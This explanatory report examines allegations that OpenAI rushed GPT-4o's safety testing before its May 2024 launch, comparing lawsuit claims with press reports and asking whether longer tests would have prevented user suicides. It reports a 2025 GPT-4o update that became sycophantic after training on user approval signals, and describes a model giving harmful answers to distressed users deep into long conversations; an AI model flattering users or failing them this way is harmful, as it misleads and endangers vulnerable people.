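# Allegations that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o

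## GPT-4o, its launch and the safety tests OpenAI had promised

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 13 May 2024. People who are suing OpenAI allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety staff and squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch a day before a Google event. They also allege that ChatGPT users died as a result. OpenAI denies that it cut corners.

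Part of this allegation is older than the lawsuits. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article that the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI had run one set of tests within a single week to meet a May launch date. The broader version came a year later, when the Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted a complaint saying that Altman's earlier deadline "made proper safety testing impossible". Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that months of testing were compressed into a week. Judging either version requires knowing which tests OpenAI had promised to run, and against which dangers.

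### The model and its launch

The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch post, describes a single neural network trained on text, images and sound together. Until then, talking to ChatGPT had required three models in a row: one turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote an answer, and a third read it aloud. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the transcription lost the speaker's tone of voice. GPT-4o answered speech in about a third of a second. On English text and code it roughly matched its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, at half the price to developers.

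When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May, it released a version that accepted text and images and produced text. It held back the new voice features for further work, some of it on safety, so few people could use them that month. The text version was available to free ChatGPT users as well as paying ones.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, presented the model in a livestream the day before Google opened I/O, its developer conference (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Rolls Out Next Evolution of ChatGPT*, 2024). Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*, noted the timing on the afternoon of the launch and described OpenAI as working to hold its lead in a crowded market. Press coverage establishes the order of the two events, but the claim that Altman chose the date because of Google comes from the plaintiffs in the lawsuit.

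### The White House commitments

OpenAI made two sets of promises about testing before it launched GPT-4o. It made the first on 21 July 2023, when it and six other companies gave the White House a list of voluntary commitments, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text. The companies promised, among other things, that both staff and outsiders would red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make them misbehave or cause harm. This testing was to pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, self-replication and societal risks such as bias. The companies also promised to publish reports on important new models, including the safety tests they had run.

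OpenAI publishes reports called system cards, which describe how it tested a model and what the tests found. It published the one for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. On launch day, the public had a few paragraphs and a table of four ratings.

The commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted at the time that a model only as capable as GPT-4 would fall outside them. OpenAI could have argued that GPT-4o was such a model, at least for text, but instead wrote in the launch post that it had evaluated GPT-4o in line with the commitments. However, the commitments were voluntary, and the companies had not promised any minimum period of testing.

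### The Preparedness Framework

Five months after the White House announcement, OpenAI issued a more detailed procedure of its own, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December. This version was in force when GPT-4o came out. It covered catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tracked four categories of such risk and graded a model in each as low, medium, high or critical. A model could be released only if it scored medium or lower in every category.

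| Category | Medium: release allowed | High: release barred |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they need | With no human help, the model finds and demonstrates valuable attacks on well-defended targets, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | The model gives existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat | The model helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create a known one |
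| Persuasion | The model persuades about as well as ordinary human writing or conversation | The model persuades as well as a figure who can change opinion across a country |
| Model autonomy | The model completes chains of varied tasks and acquires resources such as rented computers | The model does open-ended engineering work that would be a significant step towards improving itself |

Testers were to score each model twice, once without its safety measures and once with them. For the first score they would also test versions that OpenAI had specially trained for the misuse in question, to find the worst the model could do. OpenAI could release a model only if the second score was medium or below in every category. If the score was high, OpenAI could keep developing the model. If it was critical, OpenAI could only work on making the model safer until the score came down. The scorecard for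 GPT-4o, dated 8 May 2024, gives an overall rating of medium, the highest at which OpenAI could release it.

OpenAI wrote that it would run these tests before, during and after training, and again whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It set no minimum number of days or weeks. The "months" in the lawsuits therefore do not come from the framework, and a plaintiff would need other evidence that OpenAI had planned months of testing. Two other safeguards were looser than later accounts suggest. Independent auditors were to check the results, but at intervals that the company would choose. Press reports and court papers describe biologists with doctorates as part of the procedure, but the framework mentions them only in a sample scorecard, which OpenAI labelled as illustrative.

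A Preparedness team ran the tests and kept the scorecard. It reported to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appointed from across the company. The group weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designated, then decided, and the board of directors could reverse the decision. OpenAI stated that the leadership could also decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". Altman could therefore overrule his advisers on a launch without breaking the procedure, provided the rating stayed at medium or below. Even that limit depended partly on him, because the leadership also had the last word on changes to the scorecard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the version that replaced the beta in April 2025, still has the group recommend and the leadership approve or reject.

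The 2023 text does not mention suicide, emotional dependence or sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when that is false or harmful). Its closest category is persuasion. OpenAI sketched a test in which people would hold long conversations with a digital "friend", but the test was to measure whether the friend changed their political beliefs. The other examples concerned donations, phishing emails and employees tricked into running bad code.

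A critic of OpenAI might fairly reply that harm that reaches a great many users one at a time could still add up to the severe harm of many people under the definition. OpenAI had also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk it had not yet listed, so it had a way to add such a category. By May 2024 it had not done so, and the people who ran the Preparedness tests on GPT-4o were not looking for this kind of harm, however much time they had.

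### Tests for everyday harms

OpenAI also ran content-safety tests, which measure whether a model refuses, or answers safely, when someone asks for things such as violent or sexual material or help with self-harm. Different staff handled this work. In an update on its commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the Preparedness team as concerned with catastrophic risks, and separately listed the researchers who work on making models reliable and the platform safety teams that write the usage policies and watch for violations. The Post report describes the same division, between the new Preparedness team and a long-standing group that dealt with concrete harms.

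OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) covers the two kinds of testing in separate chapters, with the Preparedness results and ratings after the red teaming. More than 100 outside red teamers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024, which is far longer than a week, and more than two months of that work came before the launch. Self-harm was on their list of topics, but OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on the new risks of spoken input and output, so this doesn't mean they spent those months on the sort of conversation the lawsuits describe.

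OpenAI discussed emotional reliance outside both chapters, under "societal impacts". In early testing, it had noticed that some users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it. It said these cases appeared benign and that it meant to study the matter further. It did not score the risk or set a threshold at which it would hold a model back.

Much of the dispute depends on this division. The tests that OpenAI fitted into one week were the Preparedness tests, so anything the testers missed in their hurry would most likely have been an ability to help with hacking or weapons, say, or an unexpected skill at political persuasion. The one-week figure does not directly show how long OpenAI spent checking what ChatGPT would write to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI may have cut those checks short as well, but that claim needs separate evidence.

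The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. The company released the first draft on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes three layers: broad objectives, such as helping the user and benefiting humanity; firm rules, such as obeying the law; and defaults, such as assuming that the user means well. OpenAI planned to use it as guidance for the researchers and trainers who shape a model through human feedback. It describes what a good answer looks like but does not test whether a model gives one. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI used it to loosen the rules for conversations about suicide.

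### The people

Altman has run OpenAI throughout, except for a few days in November 2023 when the board dismissed him and then took him back. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, was one of the directors who voted to remove him, but soon reversed his position. According to the Post report, Sutskever had been absent from the company since Altman's return. He led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend). The team studied how to control AI far more capable than any that existed at the time.

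Sutskever and Leike both left in the week of the launch. OpenAI (2024) announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May, the day after GPT-4o came out. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike posted "I resigned" the same day and gave his reasons on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Goldman and Kahn (2024) also quoted Leike as saying he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time". Sutskever, by contrast, said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI. Neither man mentioned the testing of GPT-4o in the remarks that Goldman and Kahn quoted. Leike's complaint is good evidence of a long quarrel over safety inside the company, but much weaker evidence about how it tested GPT-4o that May.

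### The Raine case

Adam Raine was a high-school student in California who began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, at first for schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had caused his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In their lawyers' later revision of the filing, Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* (the Raine complaint), the parents accuse Altman of knowingly speeding up the launch while "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols".

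### GPT-4o from launch to withdrawal

- 8 May 2024: OpenAI publishes the first Model Spec and dates its risk scorecard for GPT-4o.
- 13 May 2024: OpenAI launches GPT-4o, with text and images only.
- 8 August 2024: OpenAI publishes the system card.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 and takes GPT-4o out of ChatGPT, then restores it for paying subscribers after protests. Some of them had grown attached to the model, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for a people-pleasing style.
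- 29 January 2026: OpenAI (2026) announces the model's retirement and puts its daily use at 0.1% of users.
- 13 February 2026: OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Business, enterprise and education customers keep it inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers can still build on it.

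## What was reported in 2024 and what the lawsuits added

### The Post report

The Washington Post published its account of the GPT-4o tests on 12 July 2024, two months after the launch. In the Sun Journal's reprint, three people familiar with the matter said some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the new Preparedness tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, and the Post did not say whether they worked at OpenAI.

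Before testing began, OpenAI invited its employees to a party for the model at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process." Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

The employees still expected GPT-4o to pass. But according to the Post report, many of them were dismayed that OpenAI treated the Preparedness Framework as an afterthought at its first big chance to use it. Nobody in the article said that the model was dangerous or named a risk that the testers had missed.

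The Post also quoted William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, who had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders resigned in February 2024, before these tests took place, so his remark describes earlier work at the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* gives the same date for his resignation.

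Other outlets soon repeated the story, some with broader headlines. The Post had described one new set of tests for catastrophic harm. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024), published the same day, referred in its headline to safety testing in general, and The Decoder used a similar headline. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought that OpenAI did all its safety work on GPT-4o in a week.

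### OpenAI's reply

Most of OpenAI's defence came from a representative of the Preparedness team, whom the Post also did not name. He agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said the week was long enough to complete them. He had anticipated the problem and spoke to company leaders, including Mira Murati, in April. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

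A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it received the model. It lined up human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

If this account is right, the team had tested some version of GPT-4o before the week began, and the fallback allowed OpenAI to keep its May launch date without breaking its own rules, whatever the testers found. However, the fallback could only help if the testers could recognise an alarming result in the time they had.

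The representative said of the timetable that OpenAI was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", and recalled that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She pointed to extensive internal and external tests and to the multimedia features that OpenAI had held back for more safety work, and said the company had committed to allow more time in future. In the Post report, OpenAI accepted that the tests had taken a single week under pressure but denied that they were inadequate.

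### The Wall Street Journal and Fortune

Two more accounts of the launch appeared within a week of Murati's resignation that September, the first in the Wall Street Journal on 27 September 2024. Slashdot's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, which carries the Journal's headline, mentions employees who complained of rushed launches and inadequate safety testing. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) says the Journal reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was too risky to deploy. According to a summary of the Journal's report by Beebom, a technology site, researchers had nine days for the safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check the results.

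Four days after the Journal's report, Fortune published *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), which drew on its own anonymous sources. Several people confirmed parts of the Journal's timeline. One source called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards". Another also gave the nine-day figure and said teams had worked more than 20 hours a day to meet the date. This source said the safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches for them over the commercial teams' objections, but this time she told them the timing could not change.

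Nine days and one week are close enough that both reports could describe the same rush. The Post counted only the Preparedness tests, but Kahn and colleagues wrote about safety assessments in general, so OpenAI may have rushed other teams' work too. However, their examples of what the safety teams were looking for, help with biological weapons and skill at persuasion, are both on the Preparedness list.

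The accounts disagree about whether the testers finished. The Preparedness representative told the Post that they did. Fortune reported that the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" by the launch, although the safety team's preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe. Both accounts could be true if the testers ran every test but had not yet checked the results. That would also fit the Journal's account as Beebom summarised it.

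GPT-4o's rating for persuasion may have been wrong. A source told Kahn and colleagues that a safety researcher found after the launch that the model seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion. The researcher told coworkers that the correct rating might be high, which under the framework would have barred the release. Fortune described the danger that the model might persuade someone to believe a conspiracy theory or vote a certain way. OpenAI replied that the later, higher scores came from a flaw in how those tests were done and that the correct rating was medium. It added that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. Beebom reported that researchers worked on a fix after the release, which doesn't quite fit with a mere measurement error, but its report is a second-hand summary. If the researcher was right, the hurried tests missed something.

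### The Raine complaint beside its sources

The lawsuits came almost a year later. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed by Edelson PC, the allegation about testing takes up paragraphs 96 to 103. Much of this passage comes from the Post report, including the party, the single week and the word "squeezed", but four of its claims go further than the report.

| Claim by the Raines | What the Post reported | Other evidence |
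|---|---|---|
| Altman moved the launch forward from later in 2024 to beat Google by a day | Leaders set a May date. Google's event does not come up | Kahn and colleagues and Beebom support the Google motive. No source found for a later planned date |
| OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into one week | The Preparedness tests took one week. There is nothing about planned months | No source found for a plan of months |
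| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming | Employees complained. The Post does not say who turned them down | Kahn and colleagues report that Murati refused. No source found for Altman |
| The launch triggered an exodus of safety researchers | Sutskever and Leike resigned in May. The Post does not tie this to the tests | Kahn and colleagues report many departures but do not blame the tests |

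The motive of upstaging Google has the best support. On the morning Google's conference opened, Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI's Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA 'Her'*, inferred from the dates that OpenAI might have taken some attention away from its rival. People who spoke to Kahn and colleagues said OpenAI knew that Google would show new AI features and tease a powerful model on 14 May, and chose 13 May to draw attention away from them. According to Beebom, the Journal reported that Altman wanted to launch before the event.

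OpenAI told Fortune that only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. This is hard to reconcile with what the Preparedness representative told the Post in July. He described a team that knew in April that time would be short and planned around the date.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in the year, but no source for this has turned up. If Altman did bring the launch forward by several months, he probably cut short a planned testing schedule. If OpenAI had always aimed for May and only chose the day with Google in mind, the tests might have been just as rushed without Google.

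The claim about months has the same weakness. The Raine complaint attributes it to "reports", but the Post reported only one week. Neither Fortune nor the available summaries of the Journal article mention a longer plan, and the Preparedness Framework set no minimum testing time. The closest source is an April 2025 Financial Times article about OpenAI's testing in general. As TechBriefly (2025) summarised it, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they now had days for evaluations that would normally take several months. They had had six months to review GPT-4. Someone who had worked on GPT-4 could reasonably have expected months for GPT-4o too, but that would not show that OpenAI had planned months of testing and then dropped the plan.

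It also matters which tests the Raines mean, because the outside red teaming described in OpenAI's system card had already gone on for more than two months by the launch.

The Raines allege that safety staff asked for more red teaming and Altman personally turned them down, but they cite no witness, document or article for this. The published evidence points to Murati instead. Fortune's source named her as the person who refused more time, and the Preparedness representative named her among the leaders with whom he agreed the fallback. Murati worked under Altman, and when she said that the timing could not change, she may have meant that he had fixed it. He could well be responsible for the deadline, but that would not show that he refused a request for more red teaming.

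Kahn and colleagues reported a similar dispute over a different model, o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. They wrote that Altman pushed to launch it while many teams under Murati thought it was not ready, and their source said the company overrode those objections. This makes the Raines' claim about GPT-4o more believable, but it is not evidence for it.

The Raines' lawyers make every allegation, except those about their clients' own acts and experiences, "on information and belief", the legal term for facts that a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand. They also accuse up to ten unnamed OpenAI employees of overriding recommendations to delay the launch, and up to ten unnamed investors of pressing for the launch, and say they will add the names once they learn them. Internal emails may yet prove them right about Altman, but their complaint does not show that they had any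 when they filed it.

Many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and Kahn and colleagues put the figure at nearly half of them in six months. But it is doubtful that the launch "triggered" the departures. Sutskever resigned the day after it, but he had already been away from the company for six months. According to Beebom's summary of the Journal article, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tried to win Sutskever back during those months, and at one point he suggested he would return. Brockman then told him that the company was withdrawing the offer.

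Leike's remarks quoted by the Raines are about OpenAI's priorities and a shortage of computing power for his team's research, not about the tests. Their lawyers also write that Saunders spoke out "after the rushed launch". This is true, but they leave out that he had resigned three months before the launch.

The lawyers also made smaller changes to what they borrowed from the Post. They described the Post's "one of the people" as an OpenAI employee. The Raine complaint reads as if employees had used the phrase "vaunted new preparedness protocol," which was the reporters' own. Plaintiffs have no duty to present the other side's case, and the lawyers left out that the employees expected GPT-4o to pass, that the Preparedness representative thought the week was enough, and that OpenAI had an earlier version ready to launch instead.

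### The complaints of June 2026

Plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general and two other plaintiffs repeated the Raines' account of the testing and expanded parts of it.

Florida filed first, on 1 June. The Raines had said that OpenAI "planned" months of testing, but in *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General says that GPT-4o "required" them. The state repeats, without a source, that Altman personally overruled safety staff. The next sentence, which contains the quotation about the party, has a footnote to a Futurism article. A reader might take the footnote to cover both sentences, but Futurism was summarising the Post report, which does not mention Altman overruling anyone. In another footnote, the state asserts, also without a source, that the rushed review led Sutskever and Leike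 to leave.

The other two complaints, both from Tech Justice Law, share much of their text. *Carrier v. OpenAI* concerns Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. *Lines v. OpenAI* concerns Michael Lines, a Californian who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. The lawyers write that OpenAI had scheduled GPT-4o for later in 2024, "after completing rigorous safety testing", and that Altman scrapped this plan. They cite no source for either statement.

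They cite the Financial Times article of April 2025 but mistakenly apply its remarks about a later model to GPT-4o. In a passage about GPT-4o, they write that a tester "involved in the process" called the cut in testing time "reckless". They also quote a source who said that OpenAI's safety testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important. TechBriefly attributes both remarks to a person who was testing o3. The comparison with GPT-4's six months of testing does come from the article, but the article was comparing GPT-4 with the company's practice in 2025.

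The lawsuits also describe the party differently than the Post did. The lawyers write that OpenAI sent out "RSVPs" before testing began and so pressured the safety team to finish in under one week. The term "RSVPs" appears to come from Windows Central, which mentioned the invitations near the top when it retold the Post story. In the Post story, the pressure came from the launch date, and the tests took a full week.

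Two other passages get the order of events wrong. The lawyers write that Altman responded to Leike's public criticism by promising to do more on safety, and that he "instead" rushed GPT-4o to market. Leike published that criticism on 17 May 2024, four days after the launch. The lawyers also support their account of the departures with reports that Altman had "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches, but the footnote cites a Bloomberg article of 19 November 2023, almost six months before GPT-4o came out.

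### Evidence from 2026 about Altman

The newer complaints also draw on evidence about Altman that the Raines did not have. Florida relies heavily on an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article describes Altman telling OpenAI's president in 2023 that, according to legal advice, a new model did not need a safety review. OpenAI's general counsel later said he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. The article also quotes an email in which Leike told the board that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first and safety third. None of the material that Florida's attorney general takes from the article concerns the tests on GPT-4o.

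The same is true of the testimony that Carrier's and Lines's lawyers cite from the spring 2026 trial between OpenAI and Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. The Carrier complaint cites Helen Toner, a former director, who testified that the board did not know about the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. She also said Altman had decided to launch a successor, GPT-4 Turbo, without review by the Deployment Safety Board, a body that checked new releases. If she is right, Altman had skipped a safety review before, which makes it easier to believe he hurried one in 2024.

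Murati also testified, and she should know who set the date for GPT-4o and who turned down the request for more time. According to the complaint, she said Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. The lawyers do not say which model she meant.

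## Whether longer testing would have prevented the harms

The lawsuits connect a hurried week in May 2024 to deaths in 2025. Suppose that the Post report is accurate and that Altman himself ordered the rush. It still doesn't follow that a slower launch would have saved anyone. For that, four more things have to be true:

1. The tests that OpenAI shortened were tests for this kind of harm.
2. With more time, testers would have found the failure.
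3. OpenAI would have acted on what they found.
4. The model that the users talked to was still, in the ways that matter, the one OpenAI tested in May 2024.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If one is false, the plaintiffs may still have a case against OpenAI, but it would have to be based on something other than the length of the tests.

### What OpenAI tested before the launch

OpenAI writes in the GPT-4o system card that it ran Preparedness tests throughout the model's development, with a final sweep before launch. The rushed week of testing was presumably that final sweep. The tests included 172 hacking exercises, questions about creating biological threats, and tasks a model would have to be able to do to copy itself and acquire resources.

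The persuasion tests came closest to ordinary conversation. People read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it, and OpenAI measured how much their political opinions changed. GPT-4o was more persuasive than professional writers in three of twelve comparisons, though not overall, and OpenAI rated its persuasion risk just above the threshold for medium. None of these tests involved a user in distress.

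Self-harm came up in the outside red teaming, which had four phases. In the first, ten people held single-turn conversations with early versions of the model. In the second, thirty more people held both single-turn and multi-turn conversations. In the third and fourth, groups of 65 held multi-turn conversations, with the last group using the iPhone app's voice mode. OpenAI does not report how long the conversations lasted or what the red teamers found on self-harm.

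OpenAI also used an automated classifier to score GPT-4o's text and speech answers to the company's existing written prompts for forbidden content. On self-harm instructions, the model scored 1, the maximum, in both text and speech. The text score is for the version in ChatGPT when OpenAI prepared the card, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for the version it launched on 13 May.

OpenAI did not score emotional reliance, but it wrote that users could become dependent on a model that remembers details about them. The Raines later blamed ChatGPT's memory feature for such dependence.

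The plaintiffs can reply that the same deadline probably squeezed the tests on self-harm too, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

### What more time would have shown

The Raines' best evidence of a gap in the testing comes from the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a later model. According to their lawyers at Edelson PC, the card shows that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions in single-turn tests and 73.5 percent in multi-turn tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days earlier, contains the same two figures for GPT-4o and explains where they come from.

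They come from two sets of prompts. The older set tests whether a model complies with requests for forbidden content. OpenAI's recent models did so well on it that the company could no longer learn much from it, so OpenAI built a second set, the Production Benchmarks. These conversations are closer to real use, and most have many turns. OpenAI deliberately made them harder and expected lower scores.

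In its card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says the newer set represents "challenging examples from production data". OpenAI wrote that it had built an October 2025 version of the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates did not represent average traffic. The 73.5 percent therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o failed one suicidal user in four. The score is the share of answers that another language model judged not to break OpenAI's content rules. It doesn't measure success at "identifying" self-harm, which is how the Raines' lawyers described it.

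The two sets differ in difficulty as well as length, so longer conversations can't account for the whole 26.5-point drop. OpenAI ran three other models on both sets, and their scores give some idea of how much harder the second set is.

| Model | Older set, self-harm | Production Benchmarks, self-harm instructions | Production Benchmarks, self-harm intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% | 84.9% |
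| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.9% | 89.3% |

In the instructions category, the other three models lost 8 to 10 points. The harder prompts may therefore explain about 10 points of GPT-4o's drop, and the rest looks like a real weakness. The comparison is rough because the older set combines the two self-harm categories, and because the other three are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Still, the Raines are right that GPT-4o was much worse at this than one would expect from its perfect score.

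It is less clear that testers could have found this in May 2024. OpenAI introduced the Production Benchmarks in 2025, more than a year after the launch. Three extra months of testing with only the older prompts would most likely have produced the same perfect score, so the team needed a different test more than it needed extra time.

The plaintiffs can reasonably answer that ChatGPT had been public for well over a year by the spring of 2024, so OpenAI already had plenty of real conversations from which to build a harder test, and that building one takes time. According to the system card, most of the red teamers held multi-turn conversations, which undercuts the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI relied almost entirely on one-off prompts. But OpenAI published no self-harm score from those conversations.

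The 73.5 percent may also describe a later version of GPT-4o than the one OpenAI launched. In a 2026 card, OpenAI states that its scores for older models come from their latest versions. If it did the same in August 2025, it scored a model it had retrained several times since the launch.

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement on users in crisis. The company conceded that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point someone to a hotline at first and, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented.

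OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time". The Raines' lawyers say OpenAI either found the problem in the shortened tests and launched anyway, or found it in the months that followed. They have no evidence for the first explanation, and OpenAI's wording fits the second better. But hurried testers have no time for long conversations and are likely to miss a fault that appears only after many messages, so longer testing could have made a direct difference here.

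A few more months of testing in 2024 might have exposed the risks to users' mental health, but probably only if someone at OpenAI had already thought them worth testing for. The company added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-launch tests in late 2025, and added automated simulations of long conversations later, before launching GPT-5.3 Instant. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026), it was still announcing safeguards for danger that builds up gradually.

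### What OpenAI did with warnings

On 24 and 25 April 2025, about a year after the launch, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o despite testers' doubts. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and a week later OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains each version partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

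The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and although its researchers were studying emotional reliance, it did not use their work in launch decisions. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide. OpenAI released the update because the people in the trial had liked it, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the episode as a premature release.

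This counts against the idea that OpenAI would have acted on a warning in 2024. Even when it later had more time and experience, it let favourable numbers outweigh its testers' unease. It was also slow to address emotional reliance, which it had marked for further study in the system card. This reflects badly on OpenAI, but it doesn't support the argument that longer testing would have prevented the harms, since a company that sets a warning aside after one week could do the same after three months.

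However, OpenAI acted quickly once it had clear evidence from early use, by Sunday 27 April, that the update had gone wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to block future launches over behaviour problems, even those it could not measure exactly.

OpenAI might also have taken a low score more seriously than a tester's feeling. When it tested GPT-5 on emotional reliance, the August 2025 version scored 50.7 percent and the October version 97.6 percent. On mental health, the score rose from 27.3 to 92.6 percent. The low starting scores were to be expected, because OpenAI had picked cases that its models were getting wrong, but the company evidently could fix this kind of fault within weeks. By then, however, it was facing the Raines' lawsuit. In May 2024 it was under no such pressure and had a launch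 date to meet.

OpenAI would therefore probably not have acted if testers had raised only vague worries, but it might well have acted on a score of 73.5 percent on self-harm instructions. It had no test that could produce such a score.

### How GPT-4o changed after May 2024

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly four months after the launch and died eleven months after it. OpenAI kept changing both the model and its written rules:

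- Between May 2024 and 2 May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each it repeated post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers.
- On 12 February 2025 it issued a revised Model Spec, with new wording on self-harm and mental health.
- On 11 April 2025 OpenAI issued another revision. Adam Raine died that day, so it can hardly have affected him.
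- The sycophantic update came two weeks after his death and lasted only a few days. It can't have played a part in his case, nor in that of Michael Lines, whose suicide attempt was in March.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it ran safety checks on each new version before release. If it was already doing so in 2024, the GPT-4o of spring 2025 had passed several rounds of tests since the hurried one. Each round gave OpenAI another chance to find the fault, without having to finish before Google's event.

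The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, write that Adam's time on ChatGPT rose from less than an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours a day by March 2025, and they link the increase to the February rules. His growing distress could also explain it. But if the lawyers are right, a decisive cause arose nine months after the launch, and no amount of testing in May 2024 could have revealed it.

The plaintiffs can plausibly reply that the updates left the underlying weakness in place. OpenAI's statement of August 2025 describes the trouble with long conversations as a general problem, and if the company had never tested for it properly, it had no particular reason to fix it in an update about personality. So the model that Adam used may have had the same weakness as the one OpenAI launched, even if much else had changed.

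### The refusal rule

The Raines attribute the harm to a deliberate policy as well as to a fault that testers might have caught. Their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI deliberately dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm, because refusals ended conversations. In paragraph 152, they call the weakening of safeguards over long conversations "a distraction" from this decision, although they use the same weakening as evidence against OpenAI in paragraphs 112 to 114.

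Longer testing would not have caught a deliberate rule telling the model to keep talking. Testers mostly check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so a model that followed the rule would have passed.

The lawyers respond in paragraphs 104 and 105 that the rush also led to flawed rules. They allege that OpenAI had to cut short its work on the Model Spec and so published contradictory instructions. ChatGPT had to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but it also had to assume that users meant well and could not ask them what they intended. On this view, more time would have let the safety teams test the rules and find the conflict.

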